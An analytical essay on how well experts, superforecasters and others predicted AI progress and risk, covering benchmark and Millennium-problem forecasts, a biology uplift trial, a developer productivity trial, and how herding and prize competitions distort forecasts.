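Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The same rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are not independent evidence in the experts' favour. If we count them as a single surprise of average size, they favour the experts by a factor of less than three. If they were independent, we could multiply the four ratios, and together the results would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

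The experts' lead may also owe less to their knowledge of AI than it seems. Specialists may simply expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate only if the field advances quickly. On climate technology, a different group of specialists also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

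Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in the groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

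Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain that supports relying on consensus. But the pooled forecast was only slightly more accurate than assuming no change, and there was no sign that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend. So a dissenter who predicts only that a trend will continue may sound bold while using a method with a good record.

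### Forecasts for 2025

A group with unusually high estimates of AI risk did well on one-year forecasts of AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

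| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
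| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(The starting values leave out OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, so the forecasts were less daring than the table suggests.)

Among the tests, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents had reasoned about how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking. These enthusiasts also underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to triple at most, and tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion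 gives only $19.2 billion.

The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. They can't all have been applying one rule, such as "AI will matter more than people think", or they would have been wrong in the same direction on both questions.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The first group tended to predict higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much the tests have to do with replacing human workers, and a year of results does little to settle that disagreement.

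### The Millennium Prize problems

In mathematics, a majority forecast contrasted sharply with the outcome. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI.

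That year Murphy and colleagues asked their panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, however. For 2030, the top quarter gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter at most 10%. For 2040, the top quarter gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30%.

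In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Its AI had found the solution in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which computers check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

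The experts in the top quarter were therefore much closer to the truth, but the panel's question has not formally resolved. Resolution requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. If humans were involved, a majority of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important and that the solvers probably couldn't have found the solution without AI. The Riemann proof would probably meet that last condition. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist, doubted that any human was about to find it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

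It is less certain what the Clay Institute will do. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, so it can't award a prize for either proof before late 2028. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes its president as saying in December 2026 that the institute had not decided what to do about the Riemann prize.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped to run the panel, had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% is based almost entirely on the prize rules. If the institute applies those rules strictly, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. An expert who said 3% because they thought AI was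 incapable of such mathematics would then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0009. The tenth of the panel who said 44.5% or higher would get 0.198 or worse, despite having been far more right about AI.

The questions with later dates should show which forecasts were more accurate. If the 2040 question resolves as "yes", an 81% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.036 and a 30% forecast will have 0.49, where lower is better.

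Small differences in a question's wording can also change whether a crowd's forecast looks accurate. Before the proofs, 230 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem at 38%, on a question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count as independent work, because Alpöge guided Claude towards the approach that worked. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes even OpenAI's solution as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

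Many of the experts in the top quarter cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it a couple of months after that window closed. These forecasters were therefore right that a serious team thought the problem was within reach, although they had the wrong team.

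Most experts with low forecasts either didn't mention the remark or dismissed it as corporate promotion. Some were mathematicians who argued from their own experience that AI could recombine known techniques but couldn't produce the new ideas these problems needed. That may have been a fair description of the models they had used, but it poorly predicted what models could do a year later.

Another early result led to a similar argument about what counts. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had already matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, well before superforecasters (2028), experts (2030) and the public (2033) had expected AI to pull ahead. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, objects that many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and that entrants are given the market price. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price, and none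 had clearly beaten it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, but Metaculus has also found that its professional forecasters do much better than AI in its quarterly contests.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Forecasts about AI and biological weapons went wrong in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test,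 which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of their answers.

A trial of what novices could do with AI's help gave evidence against the recent fivefold rise in risk that the two forecasts, taken at face value, implied. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and AI models, some of which had their biological safeguards switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. They had all the materials they needed but few instructions.

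In the internet group 6.6% completed all three core tasks, and in the AI group 5.2% did. That is five people against four.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict these figures before the results were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

| Group (median forecast) | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
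| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, and the table suggests that their main mistake was badly overestimating how many beginners would succeed without AI. Their medians imply that AI would add about 10 percentage points, not much more than the 8 points implied by the superforecasters' medians. People who have done laboratory work for years may forget how hard it is to learn. This is only a plausible reading, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

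The trial had nine successes in total, too few to rule out a modest benefit. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. That interval excludes the 15-point gain implied by the full sample's medians but just includes a doubling of the success rate.

An expert-level test score is compatible with a result like this. Suppose 60% of novices can work out a sound plan from the internet, and 10% have the manual skill and patience to carry one out. If the two are unrelated, 6% succeed. An AI that gave every novice a perfect plan would raise that to only 10%, however high its test score. A written test also describes the problem clearly, whereas a beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong or know what to ask. Some failures had nothing to do with biology, because the trial counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too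 many sessions as not having finished.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

In the earlier study, the median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3% and said it would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, yet surprisingly their median was also 0.3%. The panels and the definitions of an outbreak differed somewhat, and the later forecasters may have expected better safeguards. But people may also be poor at predicting how they will react to evidence, which is a reason for caution when a dissenter argues that a consensus would move if the experts took some new capability seriously.

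The trial's results will also go out of date quickly, because it tested models from the summer of 2025. The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to rise, but only to 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did so within the year. That rating is the company's judgement about what its models could enable and doesn't measure what novices manage to do with them.

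### The developers who slowed down

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them about 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers whom METR consulted had predicted even larger savings.

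People who had doubted the enthusiasm were right about those developers and those tools, but the 19% figure was soon out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, concludes from new data that later models speed developers up materially. The trial design could no longer give a reliable estimate of the gain, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, rather than do that work without AI.

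Withholding tasks can hide much of the time AI saves. For example, if AI halves the time for five of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving falls to 14%. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task takes.

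Forecasts of AI's effect on research now look cautious as well. In 2025 the average expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 28% chance that AI progress through 2030 would be slow, meaning that AI would rarely solve difficult problems and scientific breakthroughs would still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. The average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress, in which autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or even days. The remaining half went to something in between.

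By late 2026 AI had solved two of the hardest problems in mathematics, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had in 2024 and most of 2025, largely because AI was helping with the research. The slow scenario already looks wrong about research, four years before the deadline. The rapid scenario could still be wrong too, because it also includes household robots that can fix the plumbing. The institute will settle the question in December 2030 by asking a panel of experts which scenario fits best.

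### Why remembered successes flatter dissenters

People who correctly predicted the proofs of 2026 may not be reliable forecasters of catastrophe. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) found that, among economists in the Wall Street Journal's forecasting survey, those who most often predicted extreme outcomes correctly had worse records overall.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose one question in ten ends in a shock. Eighty of a hundred forecasters are careful, predicting a fifth of the shocks and raising a false alarm on 1% of the other questions. The other twenty are reckless and predict a shock half the time, more or less at random. The careful forecasters are wrong on about 9% of all questions and the reckless ones on 50%.

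When a shock arrives, 16 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones can say they predicted it. The reckless group makes up a fifth of all forecasters but 38% of those who predicted the shock. If a second shock arrives, about three careful forecasters and five reckless ones will have predicted both, so someone who picks experts by their famous successes will usually pick a reckless one.

False alarms would show which forecasters are reckless, but people tend to forget them. It helps to have a record of every forecast a person made, including the dull ones, written before the outcome was known. On the questions above, a dissenter who always said "AI will do more than the median forecast" would have been right about the Olympiad, the virology test, the Millennium problems and the companies' revenue. They would have been wrong about the novices in the laboratory, the developers in the first METR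 trial, SWE-bench and public concern. Quoting only some of these results can make either the dissenter or a sceptic look like an exceptional forecaster.

Famous failed forecasts mislead in the same way. Anyone who predicted each January that no computer would solve a Millennium problem that year was right for a quarter of a century before being wrong once, even though Connes's remark about computers sounds absurd now. A count of right and wrong forecasts doesn't show whether that is a good record, because that depends on how much the one mistake matters.

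Forecasters can also easily mistake being early to a view for being right. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. A researcher who said 2047 in the first survey was unusually early, but a year later the same answer was the median. That researcher may feel vindicated, but only other people's opinions have changed, and the machines don't exist yet.

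### From capability forecasts to catastrophe forecasts

If good short-range forecasters agreed about catastrophe, their view would deserve extra weight, even though the catastrophe questions have not been resolved. To find out whether they agree, the tournament's organisers divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risk. In the study of the laboratory trial, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.18% for a major outbreak, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but the estimates within both groups varied so widely that the gap means little.

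A forecast of catastrophe has several parts, and the resolved questions test only one of them. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2040 and thinks it would then cause a catastrophe 2% of the time. Another gives a 40% chance of such AI but thinks it would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time. Their overall estimates are 1.8% and 12%. If AI advances quickly, the first forecaster will have the better record on capabilities. But most of their disagreement is about how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe, and that record doesn't show whether 2% or 30% is closer to the truth.

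Unexpectedly fast progress in capabilities can still matter to someone whose low estimate of risk depends on progress being slow. If the second forecaster becomes certain that powerful AI is coming and changes no other belief, their estimate should rise from 12% to 30%. The same change would raise the first forecaster's estimate only from 1.8% to 2%.

Years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about which risk forecast is right. The first biological study included two estimates of the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5%. A year without one is 99.7% likely on the lower estimate and 98.5% likely on the higher. Ten such years in a row would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13, though the higher estimate is five times as large.

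The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The answers will cover a longer period than any scored so far and should help show whether skill at short-range forecasting lasts over eight years, though most will still be about what AI can do.

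## Why forecasters herd, and what it does to accuracy

The reported forecasts scored so far can leave out much of what the forecasters knew. One cause is herding, in which people report an estimate closer to the consensus than their own belief, or ignore their own evidence to follow others. Economists have two main explanations. In an information cascade, people follow earlier forecasters because they conclude that those forecasters are probably right. In the reputational explanation, people keep their own belief but shade their report toward the consensus to look well informed. In both cases, a consensus can seem to rest on far more evidence than it does.

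### Information cascades

Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory of cascades in 1992. Suppose several evaluators must each announce whether a new AI model is dangerous or safe, and the two are equally likely before testing. Each evaluator runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. They announce their verdicts in turn, each hearing the earlier verdicts but never seeing anyone else's test result. The model is dangerous, but the first two tests wrongly indicate that it is safe.

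| Evaluator | Own test | Chance of danger, given everything they know | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Safe (wrong) | 30% | Safe |
| Second | Safe (wrong) | 16% | Safe |
| Third | Dangerous | 30% | Safe |
| Fourth | Dangerous | 30% | Safe |

The second evaluator can tell from the first verdict that the first test came out "safe", and the second test does too. Together, the two results multiply the odds of danger by (3/7)², or about 0.18, which brings the chance down to 16%. The third evaluator's test correctly indicates danger, but it cancels only one of the two "safe" results. That leaves the chance of danger at 30%, so the third evaluator also announces "safe".

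The fourth evaluator knows that the third would have said "safe" whatever the third test showed, so that verdict carries no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who follows. With a hundred evaluators, about 69 of the remaining 98 tests would indicate danger, and all hundred verdicts would still be "safe". Although nobody has reasoned badly, someone who hears the hundred verdicts has learned the results of only two tests, and should still put the chance of danger at 16%.

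The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, they cancel out and the third evaluator starts afresh (assuming that evaluators whose evidence is evenly balanced go with their own test). The group therefore ends up stuck on the wrong verdict 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, of the time, however many evaluators there are. A majority vote of 101 independent tests would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

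The cascade happens because the evaluators announce their verdicts but not their evidence. If the third had said "30%" instead of "safe", the fourth could have worked out that the third test indicated danger, because a third "safe" result would have lowered the figure to 7%. The fourth would then have reached 50%, and a fifth evaluator whose test also indicated danger would have reached 70%. Forecasters of AI risk often give probabilities, which makes a pure cascade less likely among them, but a company's decision to release a model gives only a verdict.

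### Shading a forecast to look well informed

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a forecaster who wants to seem well informed to an audience. Everyone starts with the same public estimate of some quantity, say 10, and the forecaster also has a private signal, say 30. If the two are equally precise, the best forecast is their average, 20.

Suppose the audience expects the forecaster to be honest. Anyone who hears "20" can infer that the signal was 30, since only 30 averages with 10 to give 20. When the outcome is known, the audience will judge the forecaster by how close the signal came to it, because well-informed people get signals near the truth.

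The forecaster expects the outcome to be about 20, so they expect their signal of 30 to look 10 too high. They would seem better informed if the audience thought the signal had been 20, and a report of 15, halfway between 10 and 20, would give that impression. The forecaster therefore reports 15 while believing 20. In general, if the honest forecast gives the private signal a weight of *w*, the shaded one gives it *w*², which here is a quarter instead of a half.

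The incentive exists because the audience already knows the public estimate and wants to learn what the forecaster can add. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) explains that forecasters would look better informed than they are if people believed their predictions rested on private information alone.

Shading the forecast stops working once the audience expects it. They will infer a signal of 30 from a forecast of 15, so the forecaster has to report 12.5 to make them infer 20. If they expect that too, the forecaster has to report 11.25, and so on towards 10. No reporting rule that reveals the exact signal can last, because the forecaster would always gain by pretending to have a more moderate one.

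Forecasters can still credibly report whether their signal is above or below 10, but not by how much. Someone with a signal of 30 thinks the outcome will probably be above 10, so "higher than 10" is the claim most likely to make them look good. Someone with a signal below 10 has the same reason to say "lower".

If the public estimate and the signal each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10, an audience that hears "higher" should move its estimate to about 15.6, whether the signal was 12 or 50. Honest forecasts would have been 11 and 30. Hearing "higher" still reduces the audience's uncertainty, measured as variance, by about 64% as much as knowing the exact signal would. The credible reports are therefore vague, but they aren't biased towards the consensus. An expert on AI risk in this position could credibly say that the danger is greater than most colleagues think, but adding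 "ten times greater" wouldn't persuade anyone further.

The outcome depends on how the audience judges forecasters. If the audience commits in advance to grading them by the size of their errors, forecasters again do best by reporting their honest estimates. Proper scoring rules do this for probabilities. If forecasters know their own ability better than the audience does, they have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people's forecasts stray further from the public estimate. Contests that reward only the winner also encourage exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that older economic forecasters deviate more from the consensus and that older fund managers invest more boldly, which is consistent with people learning how good they are over their careers.

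An audience may never see an outcome that it can use to check a forecast of AI catastrophe. Forecasters can still have an incentive to shade their forecasts toward the consensus, because Ottaviani and Sørensen note that an audience can also judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with those of others. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation has a further reason to stay close to that company's estimate.

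### Better individuals, worse averages

Moving towards the consensus often makes one person's forecast more accurate but removes information from the group's average. With the same numbers, suppose 25 forecasters share the public estimate of 10 and each has a separate private signal. The typical errors are again 10.

| What each person reports | Weight on own signal | Expected squared error of one report | Expected squared error of the average of 25 |
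| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own signal alone | 1 | 100 | 4 |
| Honest forecast | 1/2 | 50 | 26 |
| Forecast shaded for reputation | 1/4 | 62.5 | 56.5 |

An individual forecasts most accurately by giving the signal and the public estimate equal weight. But if all 25 do this, their forecasts share the public estimate's error, which averaging can't remove, while the errors in their signals largely cancel. With two forecasters, averaging these honest forecasts would be more accurate than averaging the signals alone. With three, the two methods would be equally accurate, and with more, averaging the signals would be better. Shading forecasts for the sake of reputation makes both the individual and the group less accurate.

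Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, looked for this trade-off on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' earnings per share. Before entering a forecast, users could open a page that showed the current consensus and other users' forecasts. In the site's logs for 2012 to 2015, users who looked at the page were individually more accurate, by 0.3 to 0.7 of a cent. But for 59% of 2,127 earnings announcements, the average forecast of users who hadn't looked was more accurate than the average forecast of users who had.

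The people who looked may have been the ones with little information of their own, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the company in 2015 to rule that out. For randomly chosen stocks, randomly chosen users saw a "blind" page that hid the other users' forecasts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one that an ordinary user made within 24 hours. Across the 103 announcements with at least 15 such pairs, individual blind forecasts were worse by about 0.2 of a cent on average, but the blind consensus was closer to the actual earnings 62 times. They report a p-value below 0.0001, which looks wrong. A simple binomial test gives about 0.02, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming.

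In a pilot covering 13 of the stocks, blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as they had seen everyone else's. The consensus of their original forecasts was more accurate than the revised consensus on ten stocks, less accurate on two and equally accurate on one. Most of the differences were under half a cent, but the revised consensus was 2.9 cents closer on one stock. The original consensus had 3.2 cents less error in total on the ten stocks where it did better, and about the same amount more on the two where it did worse. The pilot is evidence that independent forecasts give the better average more often, but it doesn't show that they reduce the total error.

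Estimize found the results convincing and began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015. Its consensus had been more accurate than Wall Street analysts' consensus 57% of the time, and this rose to 64% over the following year. The site may have changed in other ways too, but Da and Huang found that growth in the number of users didn't explain the improvement.

They also found that Estimize users tended to follow people whose forecasts attracted many views, although those people were no more accurate than others. When those people were wrong early on, later forecasts didn't correct the mistake. Users' overconfidence was useful to the group, because they gave their own information more weight than was good for their individual accuracy. That moves them from the second row of the table above towards the first.

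### When social influence helps

Laboratory experiments give a less gloomy picture of social influence. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students estimated quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw either nothing, the group's average answer, or everyone's answers, depending on the question. They earned money for each answer close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with each other.

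When students saw other people's answers, the spread of estimates fell sharply, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so a range around the middle answer had to include about one more person's estimate on each side to contain the right number. Yet the students became more confident. The harm was that the group looked more reliable when it wasn't, much as the language models did in the debates described earlier.

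The average error even fell slightly in the groups that saw the average answer, because a few students' enormous guesses had inflated that average. On the murder question, the mean first answer was 838, while the median was 170 and the truth was 198. Most students had guessed too low, so seeing the inflated average happened to move their answers closer to the truth.

Social influence helped more in the experiment that Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) report in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned people to a network in which everyone had the same number of contacts, a network with one highly connected person at the centre, or a control group with no contact. According to Penn Engineering's *Penn Study*, participants made three guesses, could see their contacts' answers before revising, and earned money for accuracy. The tasks included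 counting the gumballs in a jar. Becker's 2018 dissertation, which has the same title as the paper, reports that the group's average became more accurate in the equal network. In the centralised network, the result depended on whether the central person was accurate.

Suppose three people guess 95, 140 and 185, and the true value is 100. If each moves halfway towards the average of 140, the guesses become 117.5, 140 and 162.5, and the average stays the same. But people who know the answer well tend to move less. If the first person moves only a tenth of the way and the others move halfway, the average falls to 134. The average can also shift if people see only one guess. Starting from the original guesses, if the other two see only the 185 and move halfway towards it, the average rises to 162.5. If the only guess they see is the 95, the average falls to 117.5.

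Equal influence doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. What people exchange also matters. The model in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) predicts that exchanging numbers reliably makes the average more accurate when everyone is equally influential, whereas open discussion can make it more or less accurate depending on the initial estimates.

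The timing of the first guess may explain much of the difference between these experiments and Estimize. In both laboratory studies, everyone gave an estimate before seeing anyone else's, so all of the group's information was recorded before people could influence each other. On Estimize, many users saw the consensus first, so the average never included the estimates they would have made without it.

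### Do professional forecasters herd?

Field evidence that forecasters copy each other is weaker than it first appears. *Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2018) studied analysts' earnings forecasts for companies in the United States, Europe and Japan from 1987 to 2004. The average forecast's error was three to ten times as large as the spread among the analysts' forecasts. Forecasts made a year ahead were no more accurate than assuming that earnings wouldn't change. Guedj and Bouchaud argue that only copying can explain why such inaccurate forecasts agreed so closely.

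But honest forecasters can also agree and be wrong together. If analysts read the same company accounts and a recession then surprises them, their forecasts will all miss by a similar amount even if nobody copied anyone. In the earlier model of correlated errors, a gap of this size would require a correlation of about 0.9 to 0.99 between the analysts' errors. That is very high, but shared information and shared surprises could explain much of it. For the same reason, agreement among AI experts would not prove that they are herding.

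A better test is to check which side of the forecast the outcome falls on. Suppose the consensus is 100 and a forecaster thinks 110 is the midpoint of what could happen. The outcome should then be above 110 about as often as below it. A forecaster who herds will report something like 105, and the outcome will be higher more than half the time. One who exaggerates will report 120, and the outcome will usually be lower. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati turned this into a statistic, S, the share of forecasts that overshoot the outcome in the same direction as they depart from the consensus. S should be one half for honest forecasters, less for herders and more for exaggerators.

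Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper, applied several tests to monthly forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, from the mid-1990s to 2024. S was above one half for about 77% of the forecasters. A related test examined whether each forecaster's errors depended on their distance from the consensus. Averaged over currencies and time horizons, the paper's detailed results show exaggeration in about half of the cases, herding in about 2% and neither in the rest. (Its text puts exaggeration at 31% and herding at 18%, which doesn't match.)

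One test did seem to show strong herding. Forecasters above the consensus lowered their next forecast, and those below raised it, in nearly nine cases out of ten. But the test assumed forecasters could see a consensus calculated from forecasts made at the same time as their own. When Allayioti and Garratt used an earlier consensus, which forecasters could have known, the share fell to a little under half. A forecaster may also lower an unusually high forecast simply to correct a mistake.

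Evidence that forecasters try to stand out needs the same caution, because overconfidence or noise could also produce forecasts that are too extreme. Allayioti and Garratt themselves attribute most of the differences between forecasters to differing views and random error.

Metaculus is closer to the subject of AI risk, and critics have suspected its users of copying the median to collect points. If many users did this, the spread of forecasts on a question would shrink as more people answered. In a sample of yes-or-no questions, it hardly shrank. The middle half of the forecasts spanned about 22 percentage points when four people had answered and 21 when 32 had. The median also kept moving, by an average of 7 percentage points between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd. Some people do seem to copy the median, since forecasts match it more often than its tendency to be a round number would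 explain. A stable spread also can't rule out herding that begins with the first few answers.

Nobody can run the S test on forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the test requires outcomes. Coxon's allegation about executives, if true, would be an example of shading. Given the evidence from other fields, it would be a mistake to assume that experts are actually either more or less concerned than the surveys suggest.

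### Collecting independent estimates

The simplest remedy is to ask everyone for an estimate before they see anyone else's, and to keep that first answer. This prevents a cascade because each first answer reflects the person's own evidence, without influence from the others. Averaging these answers also loses as little information as possible.

Anonymity reduces the reputational pressure to herd, because an expert whose name won't appear beside an estimate has less to gain from making it look respectable. Economists have run anonymous surveys of forecasters since 1946 partly for this reason. But anonymity doesn't prevent people from discarding their own evidence. The students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles, answered privately and had no reason to please each other, and their answers still converged. Complete anonymity also makes it impossible to build a track record, but an organiser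 can keep the names private and still score each person's forecasts once the outcomes are known.

Participants should still see the group's view after giving their own estimates, because it usually makes them individually more accurate. Everyone should see the same summary, such as the median and range, so that a famous participant doesn't have outsized influence. Participants can then revise their estimates. The organiser should publish both rounds, which Delphi studies already collect, because the first is closer to own-evidence estimates and the second to all-things-considered ones.

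*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes taking account of how far each person revises their estimate after seeing the others' answers, because people who resist may know more. This is risky for a subject like AI catastrophe, where someone may refuse to move out of knowledge or stubbornness, and there are no outcomes to show which.

A first estimate of AI risk can't be fully independent either, because most of the experts on a panel will already know the medians from earlier surveys and what their best-known colleagues have said. But partial independence can still help. The blind page on Estimize hid other users' forecasts but still showed the Wall Street consensus, and the average forecast became more accurate in most cases.

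## How competitions distort forecasts

Forecasters who worry about their reputation tend to shift their reported forecasts towards the consensus. Competition more often leads forecasters to exaggerate, which means reporting an estimate further from the consensus, or nearer to 0 or 100%, than the one they believe. Rank matters a great deal in forecasting. For example, the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, named the top 2% of its entrants the first superforecasters.

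### When only the top score wins

Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But most competitions add up the scores and reward whoever comes first, and the forecasts with the best expected score may not have the best chance of coming first.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters, here called Dana and Erik, compete for a prize on one question. Dana believes the event has an 80% chance, and Erik believes 90%. If both report honestly, Dana scores better only if the event doesn't happen, so Dana expects to win with probability 0.2. If Dana reports 95% instead, Dana wins whenever the event happens. This raises Dana's expected probability of winning to 0.8, even though it worsens Dana's expected Brier score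 from 0.16 to 0.1825.

Erik can work this out too. If both end up reporting 100%, they tie and toss a coin for the prize. Neither gains by reporting a lower number, because the lower report would win only if the event did not happen. To an outsider, both would seem certain, although neither believes the event is more than 90% likely.

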